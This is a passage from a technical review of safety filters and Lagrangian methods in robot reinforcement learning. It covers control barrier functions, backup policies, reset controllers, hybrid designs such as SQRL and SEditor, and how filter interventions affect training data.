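Here $h_k$ is the margin after $k$ steps, and $\mu$ is the largest error from treating $h$ as linear within a step. The bound requires $1-\alpha\,\Delta t$ to be at least 0 and less than 1. For a flat wall, $\mu$ is zero. With an update every 0.1 seconds, the base uses at most a fifth of its margin per step. With an update every 0.5 seconds, it could use all of its margin in one step. With an update every 0.6 seconds, it could travel 0.36 m in one step when its margin is only 0.30 m.

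Finally, the quadratic program must have a solution. With one constraint and no limits on the action, it has a closed-form solution. Motor limits or a second constraint can leave no permitted action, for example if a person walks up behind the arm while it is backing away from the wall. The filter then needs a separate rule for choosing among unsafe actions. *Control Barrier Function Based Quadratic Programs for Safety Critical Systems* (2016) demonstrated the method with actuator limits on adaptive cruise control and lane keeping. Finding a valid barrier is harder for a robot with many joints.

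### Simulating an escape

A backup CBF gets around much of that difficulty. An engineer certifies only a small safe set, such as standing still at least 0.2 m from the wall, and supplies a backup policy that steers the robot towards it. At every control step, the filter simulates the backup policy for $T$ seconds. If the simulated robot stays safe throughout and ends in the certified set, the current state counts as safe too. In symbols, the new barrier is

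$$h_b(s)=\min\Big\{\min_{0\le\tau\le T}h\big(\phi_\tau(s)\big),\;h_0\big(\phi_T(s)\big)\Big\},$$

where $\phi_\tau(s)$ is the simulated state after $\tau$ seconds, $h$ measures the margin to the original constraint, and $h_0$ is non-negative only in the certified set.

For the arm, the backup policy could be to brake as hard as possible, at 1 m/s². If the base is 0.5 m from the wall and approaching at 0.7 m/s, it stops after 0.7 seconds, 0.255 m from the wall. The starting state is therefore safe, provided the simulation covers at least 0.7 seconds. At 0.8 m/s from the same distance, the base would stop 0.18 m from the wall, which is too close, so the filter must keep it from entering that starting state.

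The filter then solves a quadratic program with a constraint for each of a finite number of points along the simulated escape. Yun, Li and Azizan (2026) explain in *Provably Safe, Yet Scalable Reinforcement Learning* that this program always has a solution, even with actuator limits, because the backup policy's action meets every constraint inside the enlarged safe set. The robot executes the permitted action closest to the task policy's proposal, which is usually not the backup action.

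Other filters switch to the backup policy outright. Model Predictive Shielding simulates one control step of the task policy followed by the backup policy. If the result is safe, the robot carries out the proposed action; otherwise, it runs the backup policy. The gatekeeper method searches for the longest period of task-policy control from which the backup policy could still recover. Kim and colleagues proved that gatekeeper leaves the task policy in control in every state where Model Predictive Shielding does, and possibly in others.

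Backup-based filters can be too cautious because they usually check whether the backup policy would keep the robot safe, even when the task policy would have stayed safe by itself. Suppose the arm's base is about to turn and follow the panel, but its backup policy brakes in a straight line. If braking would end too close to the wall, the filter intervenes, although the turn would have been safe.

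A better backup policy makes the safe set larger. Chen, Jankovic and colleagues (2021) found in *Backup Control Barrier Functions* that a good backup policy brings the safe set close to the largest possible set in many practical problems. Yun and colleagues say that hand-designed policies typically recover only a small part of that largest set, so they train the backup policy with reinforcement learning instead. A certified linear controller takes over near a resting point, so the learned part only has to get the robot there. They report 100% safety and better performance than all their baselines on lane keeping and on an aerobatic manoeuvre by a quadrotor with a ten-dimensional state.

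The learned backup policy needs no safety certificate because the filter simulates each escape before relying on it. If the backup policy is poor, the filter finds fewer safe states and the robot has less room to explore. The simulation must still be accurate, and Yun and colleagues assume known, deterministic dynamics.

In *Safe Exploration in Reinforcement Learning*, Rabiee and Safari (2023) use the same property during training. Their robot starts in a small safe set built from hand-designed backup policies and gathers experience there. It uses this experience to train another backup policy, which enlarges the set and lets the robot explore new states. They report no violations during training, but demonstrated the method only on an inverted pendulum, a much simpler system than a robot arm.

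### Filters that learn what is dangerous

Some systems are too hard to model for filters that rely on a model. A soft robotic limb bends along its whole length, and a camera image doesn't give the distance to a spill. Learned filters replace the model with a value function trained on experience, such as Recovery RL's safety critic, but they lose the formal safety guarantee.

Sue and colleagues trained such a filter with Q-learning, which estimates the long-term value of each action in each state. Their safety reward is positive in safe states and grows with distance from danger. Entering an unsafe state brings a large penalty, which increases with time to cancel the discount so that violations far in the future still affect the value. A perfect value function is positive in safe states and negative in states where a violation has become unavoidable. The filter passes a proposed action if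 its value is above zero and otherwise substitutes the action with the highest value.

Sue and colleagues proved that this rule keeps a safe robot safe, but their proof requires a perfect value function. For a learned value function, they recommend raising the threshold above zero, which makes the filter more cautious but doesn't restore the guarantee. They tested the filter on a physical soft limb that had to stay within a set region.

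In *How to Train Your Latent Control Barrier Function*, Nakamura, Bishop and colleagues (2025) built a filter that works from camera images. It learned a value function from images that people had labelled as failures or not. This function could not work as a control barrier function for two reasons. The labels had only two values, so the function was nearly flat until failure was imminent. It also learned from a cautious safety policy's actions, but the filter had to judge the task policy's actions. Nakamura and colleagues therefore trained the function to change gradually and added data from the task policy.

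One experiment compared a new filter that makes small corrections with an earlier one that switches fully to a safety policy near danger. A Franka robot arm had to lift a bag without spilling its contents. The switching filter avoided spills but could also stop the arm from lifting the bag, and it completed the task safely in 38% of trials. The new filter did so in 80%. The task policy had already been trained, so the experiment shows that small corrections help a trained policy, but not how they affect learning.

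### CBF-RL: removing the filter after training

A policy that trains behind a filter may come to rely on it. Yang and colleagues designed CBF-RL so that the robot could operate without its filter after training. During training, the filter corrects each proposed action before the simulated robot executes it, and the reward includes an extra term for the proposal:

$$r_{\text{cbf}}=\min\big(\nabla h^{\top}a^{\text{prop}}+\alpha h,\;0\big)+\exp\!\Big(-\frac{\|a^{\text{prop}}-a^{\text{exec}}\|^2}{\sigma^2}\Big)-1.$$

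The first part is how much the proposal violates the CBF condition. The rest is a penalty of at most 1 that grows with the size of the correction. Both are zero if the proposal is safe.

In the wall example, the proposal of 1.0 m/s exceeds the limit by 0.4, so the first part is $-0.4$. With $\sigma=0.5$, the value that Yang and colleagues used in their navigation task, the rest is about $-0.47$. They multiplied the total by 100, which would make the penalty about 87 points, while moving towards the goal at full speed earned 20 points per step. The policy therefore has a strong incentive to propose 0.6 m/s itself. The weight of 100 is fixed, so CBF-RL has no Lagrange multiplier and isn't a true hybrid.

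In the navigation task, a simulated point robot had to reach a goal without hitting obstacles or walls, all placed at random. Yang and colleagues trained four versions of the policy and measured how often each reached the goal in 1,000 new environments:

| Training | Success with the filter on | Success with the filter off |
|---|---|---|
| Filter and barrier reward | 99.0% | 92.7% |
| Filter only | 98.8% | 38.7% |
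| Barrier reward only | not tested | 91.9% |
| Neither | not tested | 51.4% |

When the filter was removed, the policy trained with only the filter did worse than a policy trained with no safety measures. Action aliasing is a likely reason. At 0.5 m from a wall, the filter would reduce proposals of 0.7 and 1.0 m/s to 0.6 m/s, so both would have the same result and the policy had no incentive to learn the limit.

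The barrier reward accounted for most of the safety that remained once the filter was off. Adding the filter raised success by only 0.8 percentage points, which could easily be chance with 1,000 test environments. The filter helped more when random disturbances affected the robot's motion, with the combined method succeeding 91.7% of the time and the barrier reward alone 87.6%. Yang and colleagues don't report how much results varied across repeated training runs, so even this difference could partly be chance. The filter helped more clearly during training, when both versions that used it avoided violations and learned faster.

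Removing the filter also raised the combined method's failure rate from 1.0% to 7.3%, so the policy had learned much but not all of what the filter did.

Yang and colleagues then applied the method to the Unitree G1, a humanoid robot. One barrier measured the distance to the nearest obstacle, and another kept the moving foot from hitting the next stair. They trained the policies entirely in simulation, with 4,096 copies of the robot running in parallel. They then ran the policies on the physical robot without a runtime filter, partly because noisy sensing makes such a filter hard to use on hardware.

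The physical robot avoided obstacles even when its velocity command would have driven it into them. It climbed indoor stairs up to 0.3 m high and two sets of outdoor concrete stairs. On the 0.3 m stairs, a policy trained without the CBF filter or the barrier reward caught its feet and stumbled, but this comparison doesn't separate the effects of the two. Yang and colleagues describe demonstrations on the physical robot but don't give failure rates. The tests show that safe behaviour learned in simulation can carry over to hardware. Because the filter was used only in simulation, they don't show whether it can protect a physical robot while it learns.

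### Leave No Trace: stopping before the way back is lost

CBF filters need someone to specify in advance which states are unsafe. In *Leave no Trace*, Eysenbach and colleagues avoided much of that work by treating an action as safe if the robot could undo its effects. They trained a reset controller with a reward that is high near the robot's starting states. The controller learns a value $Q_{\text{reset}}(s,a)$ that estimates how well it can return to those states after the robot takes action $a$ in state $s$. If the reset reward is 1 for success and 0 otherwise, this value is the probability that the reset will succeed.

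The reset controller vetoes any proposed action whose value is below a threshold $Q_{\min}$. A veto ends the task policy's attempt, whereas in Recovery RL the task policy can regain control at the next step. If the reset controller fails in a set number of consecutive episodes, the algorithm requests a hard reset, which on a physical robot usually requires a person's help.

Early estimates of the reset value are unreliable in unfamiliar states, so Eysenbach and colleagues trained 20 value networks and usually stopped an attempt if any network's estimate was below the threshold. With only one network, the robot failed to learn a pushing task and still needed many hard resets.

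All the experiments were in simulation. In the pushing task, where the robot could knock a puck out of reach, it needed half as many hard resets as with ordinary training and eventually earned the same reward, although it learned somewhat more slowly. A running robot on a cliff needed about a tenth as many hard resets and ended with a much higher reward, probably because it spent less time stuck. Raising the threshold cut hard resets further. In a small grid world, raising it from 0 to 0.4 reduced them by 78% without lengthening training.

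In the pushing task, allowing the reset controller four attempts instead of one reduced hard resets by a further factor of 2.5 but lowered the reward by less than 25%. The robot uses the extra attempts to try to get out of states it may never escape.

A reset controller guards against irreversible actions, which are not always the unsafe ones. If the sanding arm bumps the wall gently and can roll straight back, its reset value may stay high, and the controller won't prevent the bump. If the arm pushes a harmless offcut of wood out of reach, the reset value may fall to zero. Eysenbach and colleagues also acknowledge that the robot can't learn to avoid an irreversible state until it has reached that state or a similar one. They add that their method treats all hard resets as equally bad, whether the robot has broken a wine glass or pushed a block off the table.

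### Back to Base: a barrier with a deadline

*Back to Base* (Begzadić, Shinde and colleagues, 2025) combines a barrier filter with the goal of returning to a target region, such as a charging station. The engineer specifies the target region, a failure region, and a deadline. The method then computes a value $V(s,t)$, which is non-negative exactly when the robot can reach the target by the deadline while avoiding failure, even under the worst disturbance the model allows. The method assumes the robot can stay safely in the target region once it arrives.

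The filter uses $V$ as its barrier, with an extra term for the passage of time:

$$\frac{\partial V}{\partial t}+\min_{\text{disturbance}}\nabla V^{\top}\dot s\;\ge\;-\alpha\,V.$$

The same program then finds the permitted action closest to the proposal. The safe region shrinks as the deadline approaches. If the sanding arm's base can travel at 0.5 m/s, it may be up to 5 m from its charging station with ten seconds left and a clear path, but must be within 1 m with two seconds left. The task policy can therefore explore freely early in the episode but has less and less choice towards the end.

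Begzadić and colleagues tested this on a simulated cart with a pole that had to swing upright. The cart had to stay away from the ends of its track, and the pole had to avoid a range of angles on one side. At the end of each 15-second episode, the cart had to be back in a small target region, almost motionless.

Standard SAC training without a filter violated a constraint in 99.4% of episodes. A filter that only avoided failure cut this to 0.56%, and the new filter cut it to 0.07%. Another version, which started each episode where the last one had ended, without an external reset, had no violations. The absolute difference between the two filters is very small. Their percentages would fit eight unsafe episodes in about 1,420 for the filter that only avoided failure and one in the same number for the new filter.

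More importantly, the filter that only avoided failure left the cart far from the target at the end of the episodes, while the new filter reliably brought it back. Rewards over the first ten seconds were similar for all methods, so requiring the cart to return did little harm to learning.

The cart-pole system has only four state variables, and Begzadić and colleagues knew its dynamics. The computation behind $V$ grows exponentially with the number of variables, so a robot arm would need an approximation, and the guarantee would depend on how accurate that approximation is. Begzadić and colleagues also expect a policy trained with the filter to still need it after training, which is consistent with the poor results of the filter-only policy in CBF-RL.

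### Comparing the mechanisms

| Mechanism | When it acts | What it must know | Exploration it forbids |
|---|---|---|---|
| CBF filter | When the proposed action would reduce the margin too quickly | A valid barrier, the dynamics and the actuator limits | Leaving the safe region, and approaching its edge too fast |
| Backup CBF | When the proposed action would reduce the margin of the simulated escape too quickly | The dynamics, a small certified set and a backup policy | States from which the backup policy can't escape in time |
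| Learned filter | When the learned value reaches a threshold | Experience that includes violations or labelled failures | Any action with too low a value, even if the estimate is wrong |
| *Leave no Trace* | When the reset value falls below $Q_{\min}$ | A reset reward and a way to detect a successful reset | Actions that the reset controller doesn't expect to undo |
| *Back to Base* | When the proposed action would endanger a safe return by the deadline | The dynamics, disturbance limits, failure region, target and deadline | States too far from the target for the time left |

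A filter based on a correct model works from the first step of training, which is a major advantage on a physical robot. *Leave no Trace* has to learn which states are irreversible by getting stuck in some of them, and Recovery RL needs recorded violations before it starts. Model-based filters are therefore better for dangers that an engineer can describe accurately and that the robot must never experience, such as driving into the wall.

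How much exploration they forbid can also change during training. An ordinary CBF filter blocks the same actions in a given state throughout training, even if its margins prove wider than necessary. In *Leave no Trace*, the permitted region grows as the reset controller improves, and the region permitted by Rabiee and Safari's filter grows in a similar way while keeping its model-based guarantee. For the sanding arm, a fixed barrier would suit the wall, whose position an engineer can measure. A learned reset controller would suit problems such as jamming the tool under a clamp, which are hard to describe in advance and minor enough to let happen a few times.

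## How are a Lagrangian learner and an intervening mechanism joined in one training loop?

In a true hybrid, the safety mechanism acts at every control step, and the Lagrangian learner trains on the data those steps produce. For the sanding arm, with a budget for contact force and a filter that guards the wall, the loop could run as follows:

1. The task policy reads the state $s$ and proposes an action $a^{\text{prop}}$.
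2. The filter checks the proposal and either passes it or substitutes another action.
3. The arm carries out the executed action $a^{\text{exec}}$. Its sensors measure the next state $s'$, the reward $r$ and the force cost $c$.
4. The computer stores $(s,a^{\text{prop}},a^{\text{exec}},r,c,i,s')$, where $i$ is 1 if the filter changed the action and 0 otherwise. Cost and intervention need separate entries because the arm can press too hard without an intervention, and the filter can intervene when the force is zero.
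5. The learner updates two networks from a batch of stored steps. The reward critic $Q_R(s,a)$ estimates the return that follows an action, and the cost critic $Q_C(s,a)$ estimates the cumulative cost.
6. The learner adjusts the task policy to raise $Q_R-\lambda Q_C$.
7. It compares recent cost with the budget and raises or lowers $\lambda$.

### Choices that change the loop

A designer first has to decide what the multiplier penalizes. It can be a cost that the filter doesn't address, such as contact force, or the same danger that the filter guards against, such as hitting the wall. The arrangement suggested earlier for the sanding arm takes the first approach. The published hybrids described here mostly take the second, so that the mechanism protects the robot while the multiplier's penalty trains the task policy to need less protection. They therefore provide little evidence about handling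 soft costs and hard constraints separately.

The cost critic also needs a policy to evaluate. It learns from the recursion

$$Q_C(s,a)=c+\gamma\,\mathbb{E}\big[Q_C(s',a')\big],$$

and the next action $a'$ can come from the composite policy or from the task policy alone. Suppose the task policy would drive the arm into the wall, but the filter would stop it 0.2 m short. With $a'$ from the composite policy, the critic predicts no force from a collision. With $a'$ from the task policy, it has to estimate the force of a collision that the filter has never let happen.

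The intervening mechanism can stay fixed or learn alongside the task policy. A fixed filter gives the task policy a stable problem to solve. If the filter also learns, the same proposed action can lead to different executed actions at different points in training, so the task policy has to keep adapting.

### SQRL: rejecting risky samples

SQRL uses a single safety critic for both the filter and the multiplier. In *Learning to be Safe*, Srinivasan, Eysenbach and colleagues (2020) first trained the critic on an easier task where failure was acceptable, then used it to limit failures while the robot learned a target task. SQRL performed worse than Recovery RL in Thananjeyan and colleagues' comparison.

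The critic uses the same recursion as Recovery RL's critic and estimates risk under the filtered policy. Srinivasan and colleagues trained it on a small buffer of recent episodes, collected with the filter on. With all the data since the start of pretraining, the critic could overestimate the risk of a cautious action merely because an early, unsafe policy had crashed soon after taking it. In the recent episodes, they favoured actions just below the risk threshold so that the critic would learn where the boundary lay.

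On the target task, the filter draws several candidate actions from the task policy and discards any whose risk exceeds the threshold $\varepsilon_{\text{risk}}$. The robot executes one of the rest, chosen in proportion to its probability under the task policy. If no candidate passes, the robot executes the least risky one. In the experiments, these last-resort actions typically steadied the robot but limited its reward for the rest of the episode.

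Leaving out SAC's bonus for randomness, the task policy maximises

$$\mathbb{E}\big[r+\lambda\,\big(\varepsilon_{\text{risk}}-Q_{\text{risk}}(s,a^{\text{prop}})\big)\big].$$

The multiplier $\lambda$ rises when the average predicted risk of the proposed actions is above the threshold. Suppose the threshold is 0.1 and the sanding arm's task policy proposes five actions with risks of 0.02, 0.05, 0.08, 0.30 and 0.60. The filter discards the last two, so the executed action has a risk of at most 0.08. But the average risk of all five is 0.21, so the multiplier rises, which pushes the task policy away from proposing actions that the filter would reject. If the multiplier were updated using only the three permitted actions, whose average risk is 0.05, it would fall.

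Because the filter and the multiplier share a critic, its mistakes affect both. If the critic rates a dangerous action as low-risk, the filter allows it and the multiplier doesn't penalise it. Failures during the target task don't correct this error, because the multiplier depends only on predicted risk and the published algorithm doesn't update the critic during that task. Srinivasan and colleagues proved that every policy during target-task training stays within the risk threshold, but the proof assumes an accurate critic, pretraining data that cover everything the robot will meet, and a safe action in every safe state.

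SQRL's results also depend on the threshold. *Safe Autonomous Racing via Approximate Reachability on Ego-vision* (2021) compared safety critics on a double integrator, a point mass whose acceleration is the action. SQRL's critic identified most of the safe states, but its accuracy depended heavily on the threshold. Srinivasan and colleagues tuned the threshold during pretraining because tuning it on the target task would be unsafe. In a simulated navigation task with a narrow bridge between two lava pits, the robot took the long way round with a threshold of 0.05 and went straight between the pits with a threshold of 0.2.

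All their experiments were in simulation:

- On the navigation task, SQRL fell in only 1% of episodes during learning.
- A small four-legged robot, pretrained to run at 0.3 m/s, had to learn to run at 0.4 m/s. It fell about 5% of the time, and ordinary SAC fell about three times as often.
- A five-fingered hand had to rotate a cube further than in pretraining. SQRL dropped the cube less than any other method, but SAC became better at the task.

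The SAC comparison removes the safety critic, and with it both the filter and the multiplier. Srinivasan and colleagues didn't test a version with the filter but no multiplier, so their results don't show how much the multiplier contributed.

### SEditor: a second policy that corrects the first

SEditor replaces SQRL's accept-or-reject test with a learned correction. Yu, Xu and Zhang (2022), in *Towards Safe Reinforcement Learning with a Safety Editor Policy*, trained a task policy together with a second policy, the safety editor. The editor reads the state and the proposed action and outputs a correction $\Delta a$:

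$$a^{\text{exec}}=\operatorname{clip}\big(a^{\text{prop}}+2\,\Delta a,\,-A,\,A\big).$$

Clipping keeps the result within the action limits $\pm A$. The factor of 2 lets the editor override any proposal. With limits of $\pm1$, for example, a correction of $-1$ turns full speed forwards into full speed backwards. When the robot is far from obstacles, most proposals are safe, so most corrections can stay near zero.

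The task policy maximises only $Q_R(s,a^{\text{exec}})$, the return expected after the correction. The multiplier appears in the editor's objective, which is to minimise

$$\lambda\,Q_C(s,a^{\text{exec}})+\max\big(0,\;Q_R(s,a^{\text{prop}})-Q_R(s,a^{\text{exec}})\big).$$

The second term is the reward lost by making the correction. Suppose the sanding arm proposes a fast move with an expected return of 10 and an expected cost of 4. Slowing down would change these to 9 and 1, and stopping would change them to 5 and 0. At $\lambda=0.5$, the editor's totals are 2 for no correction, 1.5 for slowing down and 5 for stopping, so it picks the lowest and slows the arm down. At $\lambda=5$, the totals are 20, 6 and 5, so it stops the arm.

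Both critics evaluate the composite policy. The multiplier uses the measured cost of that policy's latest steps, so it rises if the robot breaks constraints more often than the target rate even with the editor active. Because the editor trains on long-term cost, it can learn to change an action well before a collision becomes unavoidable.

However, SEditor has to learn this by colliding, because it starts without a model, offline data or pretraining. Yu and colleagues expect it to meet its cost budget only eventually. They recommend it for training in simulation or where the robot has other protection from damage, so it couldn't be the sanding arm's only protection from the wall.

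Yu and colleagues tested SEditor on 12 Safety Gym tasks in which a simple point robot or a simulated car had to reach a goal, press a button or push a box. The target was at most one violation per 2,000 steps, 50 times stricter than in the original benchmark. To make that possible, they gave the robots a distance sensor with 64 beams instead of 16. They scored each method by its success rate relative to unconstrained SAC and reduced the score in proportion if the method exceeded the violation target.

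The most useful baseline was SAC with a multiplier and a policy network twice the usual size, which gave it about the same capacity as SEditor's two policies. Over nine training runs on each of the 12 tasks, SEditor averaged 1.12 and this baseline 0.74. Most of the difference came from the four pushing tasks, where SEditor averaged 1.46 and the baseline 0.58. On the other eight tasks, the averages were 0.96 and 0.83. PPO with a multiplier scored 0.04 overall because it missed every violation target.

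The robots' paths suggest that SEditor helped by redirecting the robot around obstacles so it could keep exploring. Early in training, obstacles confined the Lagrangian baseline to a small area. Yu and colleagues also tried an editor that replaced the whole action instead of adding a correction, and it earned clearly less reward.

This is good evidence for splitting the work between two policies, at least in simulation. It is weaker evidence for adding a filter to an ordinary Lagrangian learner, because SEditor also removes the cost penalty from the task policy. Even at the end of training, SEditor's violation rate sometimes rose above the target.

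### BLAC: barriers in the objective and a backup controller

Kushwaha and Biron describe the Barrier-Lyapunov Actor-Critic (BLAC) as a Lagrangian learner with a backup controller. BLAC needs much more prior knowledge than SEditor. *Stable and Safe Reinforcement Learning via a Barrier-Lyapunov Actor-Critic Approach* (Zhao, Gatsis and Papachristodoulou, 2023) assumes that an engineer supplies the barrier functions and an approximate model of the robot. A Gaussian process, a statistical method that also estimates the uncertainty of its predictions, learns what the model leaves out.

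BLAC penalises the task policy for breaking either of two conditions. The barrier condition limits how much of the safety margin $h$ the robot may use in one step. For a predicted next state $\hat s'$, the size of the violation is

$$v_h=\max\big(0,\;(1-\eta)\,h(s)-h(\hat s')\big).$$

If the sanding arm has a margin of 0.30 m and $\eta=0.2$, it must still have at least 0.24 m after the step. A proposal that would leave 0.20 m violates this requirement by 0.04 m.

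The stability condition requires progress towards a goal. It uses a Lyapunov function $L$, here a learned estimate of the robot's discounted future distance from its goal, which must shrink by at least a fraction $\beta$ at each step:

$$v_L=\max\big(0,\;L(\hat s')-(1-\beta)\,L(s)\big).$$

The learner averages each violation over a batch of stored states. If $V(\pi)$ is SAC's usual objective and $\bar v_j$ is the average violation of condition $j$, the task policy minimises the augmented Lagrangian

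$$-V(\pi)+\sum_j\Big(\lambda_j\bar v_j+\frac{\rho_j}{2}\bar v_j^2\Big).$$

The squared terms penalise violations even before the multipliers grow, and their weights $\rho_j$ increase during training. Zhao and colleagues chose this form partly because the learning rates of ordinary multiplier methods can be hard to tune. But the multipliers cannot decrease, as with a budget of zero.

Sometimes no action meets both the stability and barrier conditions. If an obstacle stands between the robot and its goal, the stability condition requires progress and the barrier condition forbids it, so the robot can get stuck. A backup controller then takes over. It chooses an action by solving a quadratic program that favours staying close to a preset command and moving towards the goal, subject to the barrier conditions. The program allows violations of these conditions at a high penalty. It therefore always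 has a solution, but the backup controller can't guarantee safety.

An engineer has to write the rules for switching between the task policy and the backup controller. In one simulated task, a wheeled robot had to reach a goal among obstacles. The backup controller took over when the robot got stuck and returned control once the robot moved far enough away or a time limit passed. The published algorithm stores data and updates the task policy only while the task policy is in control, so the learner gets no experience from the steps that freed the robot.

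In the other task, the learner controlled the fourth car in a line of five and had to keep a set distance from the car in front. Over ten runs of each task, BLAC earned more reward and had fewer violations than PPO and TRPO (a related algorithm) with multipliers. On the car task, violations soon fell to zero.

Those baselines had no barrier functions, so the comparison partly measures the value of that extra knowledge. Zhao and colleagues tested BLAC without the stability condition but not without the backup controller, so it isn't clear whether the multipliers or the backup controller prevented the violations. They tested only barriers that respond immediately to an action, which excludes a plain distance barrier on a base driven by motor force.

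### Adaptive shielding: what does the filter add?

A filter's model can become wrong when the floor gets slippery or the robot picks up a load. Kwon, Ingebrand and colleagues designed a safety filter, or shield, that adjusts to such changes without retraining (*Adaptive Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning under Hidden-Parameter Dynamics Shifts*, 2025). They added it to Lagrangian learners, including PPO-Lagrangian (PPO with a multiplier).

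The shield uses a set of networks trained beforehand on recorded motion. During an episode, it finds the weighted combination of their outputs that best fits the robot's recent movements, and uses that combination to predict the next state. It then works as follows:

1. If the robot is far enough from every obstacle, it executes the task policy's action without further checks.
2. Otherwise, the shield draws several candidate actions from the task policy and predicts where each would lead.
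3. It scores each candidate by its predicted clearance beyond the safety limit, minus twice an error margin based on recent prediction errors.
4. It picks at random among the highest-scoring candidates with positive scores. If there are none, it picks the candidate with the highest score.

For example, a candidate with 0.15 m of predicted clearance and an error margin of 0.05 m has a score of 0.05 and passes. If worse predictions raise the margin to 0.10 m, the score falls to $-0.05$ and the candidate fails.

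Kwon and colleagues set the error margin so that it should be too small on about 2% of steps. Their proof allows unsafe steps at that rate even if a safe action is always available. That rate might be acceptable for brushing against soft obstacles but not for hitting a wall.

They also added a regulariser to the task policy's objective, a fixed-weight penalty that discourages the policy from concentrating on actions with high expected cost. The penalty stays between 0 and 1 before weighting, so it can't grow without limit as a multiplier can.

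The tests used a point robot and a car in an updated version of Safety Gym, with friction, mass and other properties changing between episodes. The budget for violations was zero. The table shows the percentage of steps with a violation near the end of training, averaged over three runs. The regulariser's weight is 1, and the shield considers 20 candidates, the number that gave the lowest average violation rate.

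| Task | PPO-Lagrangian | With regulariser | With regulariser and shield |
|---|---|---|---|
| Point, goal | 3.35 | 2.79 | 2.75 |
| Point, button | 2.94 | 2.44 | 2.67 |
| Point, push | 1.15 | 0.59 | 0.82 |
| Point, circle | 13.38 | 2.15 | 2.03 |
| Car, goal | 3.36 | 3.60 | 3.43 |
| Car, button | 3.58 | 3.78 | 2.64 |
| Car, push | 1.14 | 0.99 | 1.22 |
| Car, circle | 2.57 | 1.74 | 0.93 |
| Average | 3.93 | 2.26 | 2.06 |

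Most of the average improvement came from the regulariser, and most of that came from one task, the point robot's circle. Adding the shield reduced violations on five tasks and increased them on three. With 5, 10 or 50 candidates, the average was between 2.29% and 2.60%, slightly worse than with the regulariser alone. These results don't show a reliable benefit from the shield, although there is no test of PPO-Lagrangian with the shield alone.

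Kwon and colleagues tested each part separately with RCPO, the other multiplier method. They report that the regulariser and the shield each reduced violations and worked best together. Their detailed results are less clear, because RCPO alone averaged 1.70% over the eight tasks, and versions with both parts averaged between 1.56% and 1.73%, depending on the number of candidates. However, the shielded learner was at a disadvantage because it had to infer the friction and mass, while the baselines received the true values.

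Kwon and colleagues attribute the uneven effect of the number of candidates to prediction errors and random sampling. The shield's short horizon may also contribute to its weak results. It usually predicts only one or two steps ahead, so it can miss a collision that the robot no longer has room to avoid. It also chooses only among the task policy's candidate actions, which may all be bad.

### Pricing the distance to safety

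In a more recent design, the multiplier sets the penalty for how far each proposal is from being safe. Cirrincione and Fagiolini (2026), in *Temporal Attention for Adaptive Control of Euler-Lagrange Systems with Unobservable Memory*, trained a policy with SAC to choose the gains of a conventional arm controller, which determine how strongly the controller corrects errors. Gains are admissible in a given state if they make a Lyapunov function of the arm's state shrink at a required rate. This condition is linear in the gains, so the admissible gains nearest to the policy's proposal are easy to compute.

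If $\ell$ is the tracking cost and $\Pi(s)$ is the admissible set, the policy minimises

$$\mathbb{E}[\ell]+\lambda\,\mathbb{E}\big[\operatorname{dist}\big(a^{\text{prop}},\Pi(s)\big)\big].$$

At runtime, a filter replaces any inadmissible proposal with the nearest admissible gains. The policy receives a larger penalty when its proposal needs a larger correction. In Cirrincione and Fagiolini's earlier work, the filter intervened on about 70% of steps on a seven-joint arm, a problem they wanted to avoid.

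The paper argues that interventions disappear once training reaches the optimum, which follows if the optimal policy proposes only admissible gains. It also claims that the intervention rate during training is at most a constant times the average distance from the proposed gains to the admissible set. That can't hold in general, because if every proposal is just outside the set, the average distance is tiny but the filter intervenes at every step. In practice, the multiplier may make corrections smaller without making them much rarer. The highlighted experiments compare neural network designs on a simulated two-joint arm, so they don't settle whether corrections become much rarer.

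None of these five designs was tested on a physical robot in the published experiments:

| Hybrid | Where the multiplier acts | What intervenes | What must be known beforehand | Tried on hardware? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SQRL | On the predicted risk of the task policy's proposals | A filter that rejects risky candidates | A safety critic from a task where failures are acceptable | No |
| SEditor | On expected cost in the editor's objective | A learned correction to the proposed action | Nothing, but the robot needs a signal that reports violations | No |
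| BLAC | On predicted violations of the barrier and stability conditions | A backup controller that solves a quadratic program | Barrier functions, an approximate model and switching rules | No |
| Adaptive shielding with PPO-Lagrangian | On cost in the task policy's objective | A filter that ranks candidates by predicted clearance | Recorded motion for the prediction model, and a way to measure clearance | No |
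| Cirrincione and Fagiolini | On the distance from proposed to admissible gains | A filter that substitutes the nearest admissible gains | A model of the arm and a conventional controller with adjustable gains | No |

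## What does intervention do to the data the task policy learns from?

All these hybrids train the task policy on steps that a safety mechanism may have changed. Suppose the sanding arm's base is 0.5 m from the wall, where the CBF filter from the earlier example limits its approach to 0.6 m/s. If the task policy proposes 1.0 m/s, the filter slows the base to 0.6 m/s, and the learner must attribute the resulting reward and next state to one of the two speeds.

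### Which action to store

The right choice depends partly on the learning algorithm. On-policy algorithms such as PPO learn only from actions that the current policy has just chosen. Off-policy algorithms such as SAC can also learn from older data and from other controllers' actions.

An on-policy algorithm makes an action more likely if its result was better than expected and less likely if it was worse. In its simplest form, the update follows the gradient

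$$\nabla_\theta J=\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t A_t\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(a_t\mid s_t)\Big],$$

where $\theta$ stands for the policy's parameters and the advantage $A_t$ measures how much better the result was than expected. Suppose the task policy draws its approach speed from a normal distribution with a mean of 0.8 m/s and a standard deviation of 0.2. For the mean, the gradient of the log-probability is $(a-0.8)/0.2^2$. If the policy proposes 1.0 m/s and the result is better than expected, storing the proposed action gives $+5$ and raises the mean. Storing the executed action gives $-5$ and lowers it.

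Only the first update is correct for the filtered arm. Over the actions that the policy draws, these gradient terms average zero, so a return that is the same for every action leaves the policy unchanged. Over the executed actions, the terms average about $-5.4$ because the filter has replaced every draw above 0.6 with 0.6. Weighting them by raw returns would lower the mean speed if every speed earned the same positive return, and raise it if every speed earned the same negative return. Subtracting the average return removes this error only if the intervened steps earn exactly the average return.

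In *Safety Filtering While Training*, Pizarro Bejarano, Brunke and Schoellig (2024) say that on-policy algorithms must store the action the policy proposed. For off-policy algorithms, they accept either that action or the filter's, since the learner can treat the filter as an expert and learn from its actions.

An off-policy critic estimates the value of the action recorded in the data. If that is the executed action, the critic correctly learns what happens at 0.6 m/s but has to extrapolate to faster approaches from the same position, because the data contain no examples of them. If reward increased with speed up to 0.6 m/s, the critic may wrongly predict that 1.0 m/s would be better still, and the task policy will keep proposing it. If the data instead record the proposed action, the critic learns that proposing 1.0 m/s moves the base at 0.6 m/s, which is true only in an arm with the filter.

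A learner can also use both the proposed and the executed action, as Recovery RL does with its two buffers. Another option is to train the critic on executed actions but evaluate the policy's log-probability at the proposed action.

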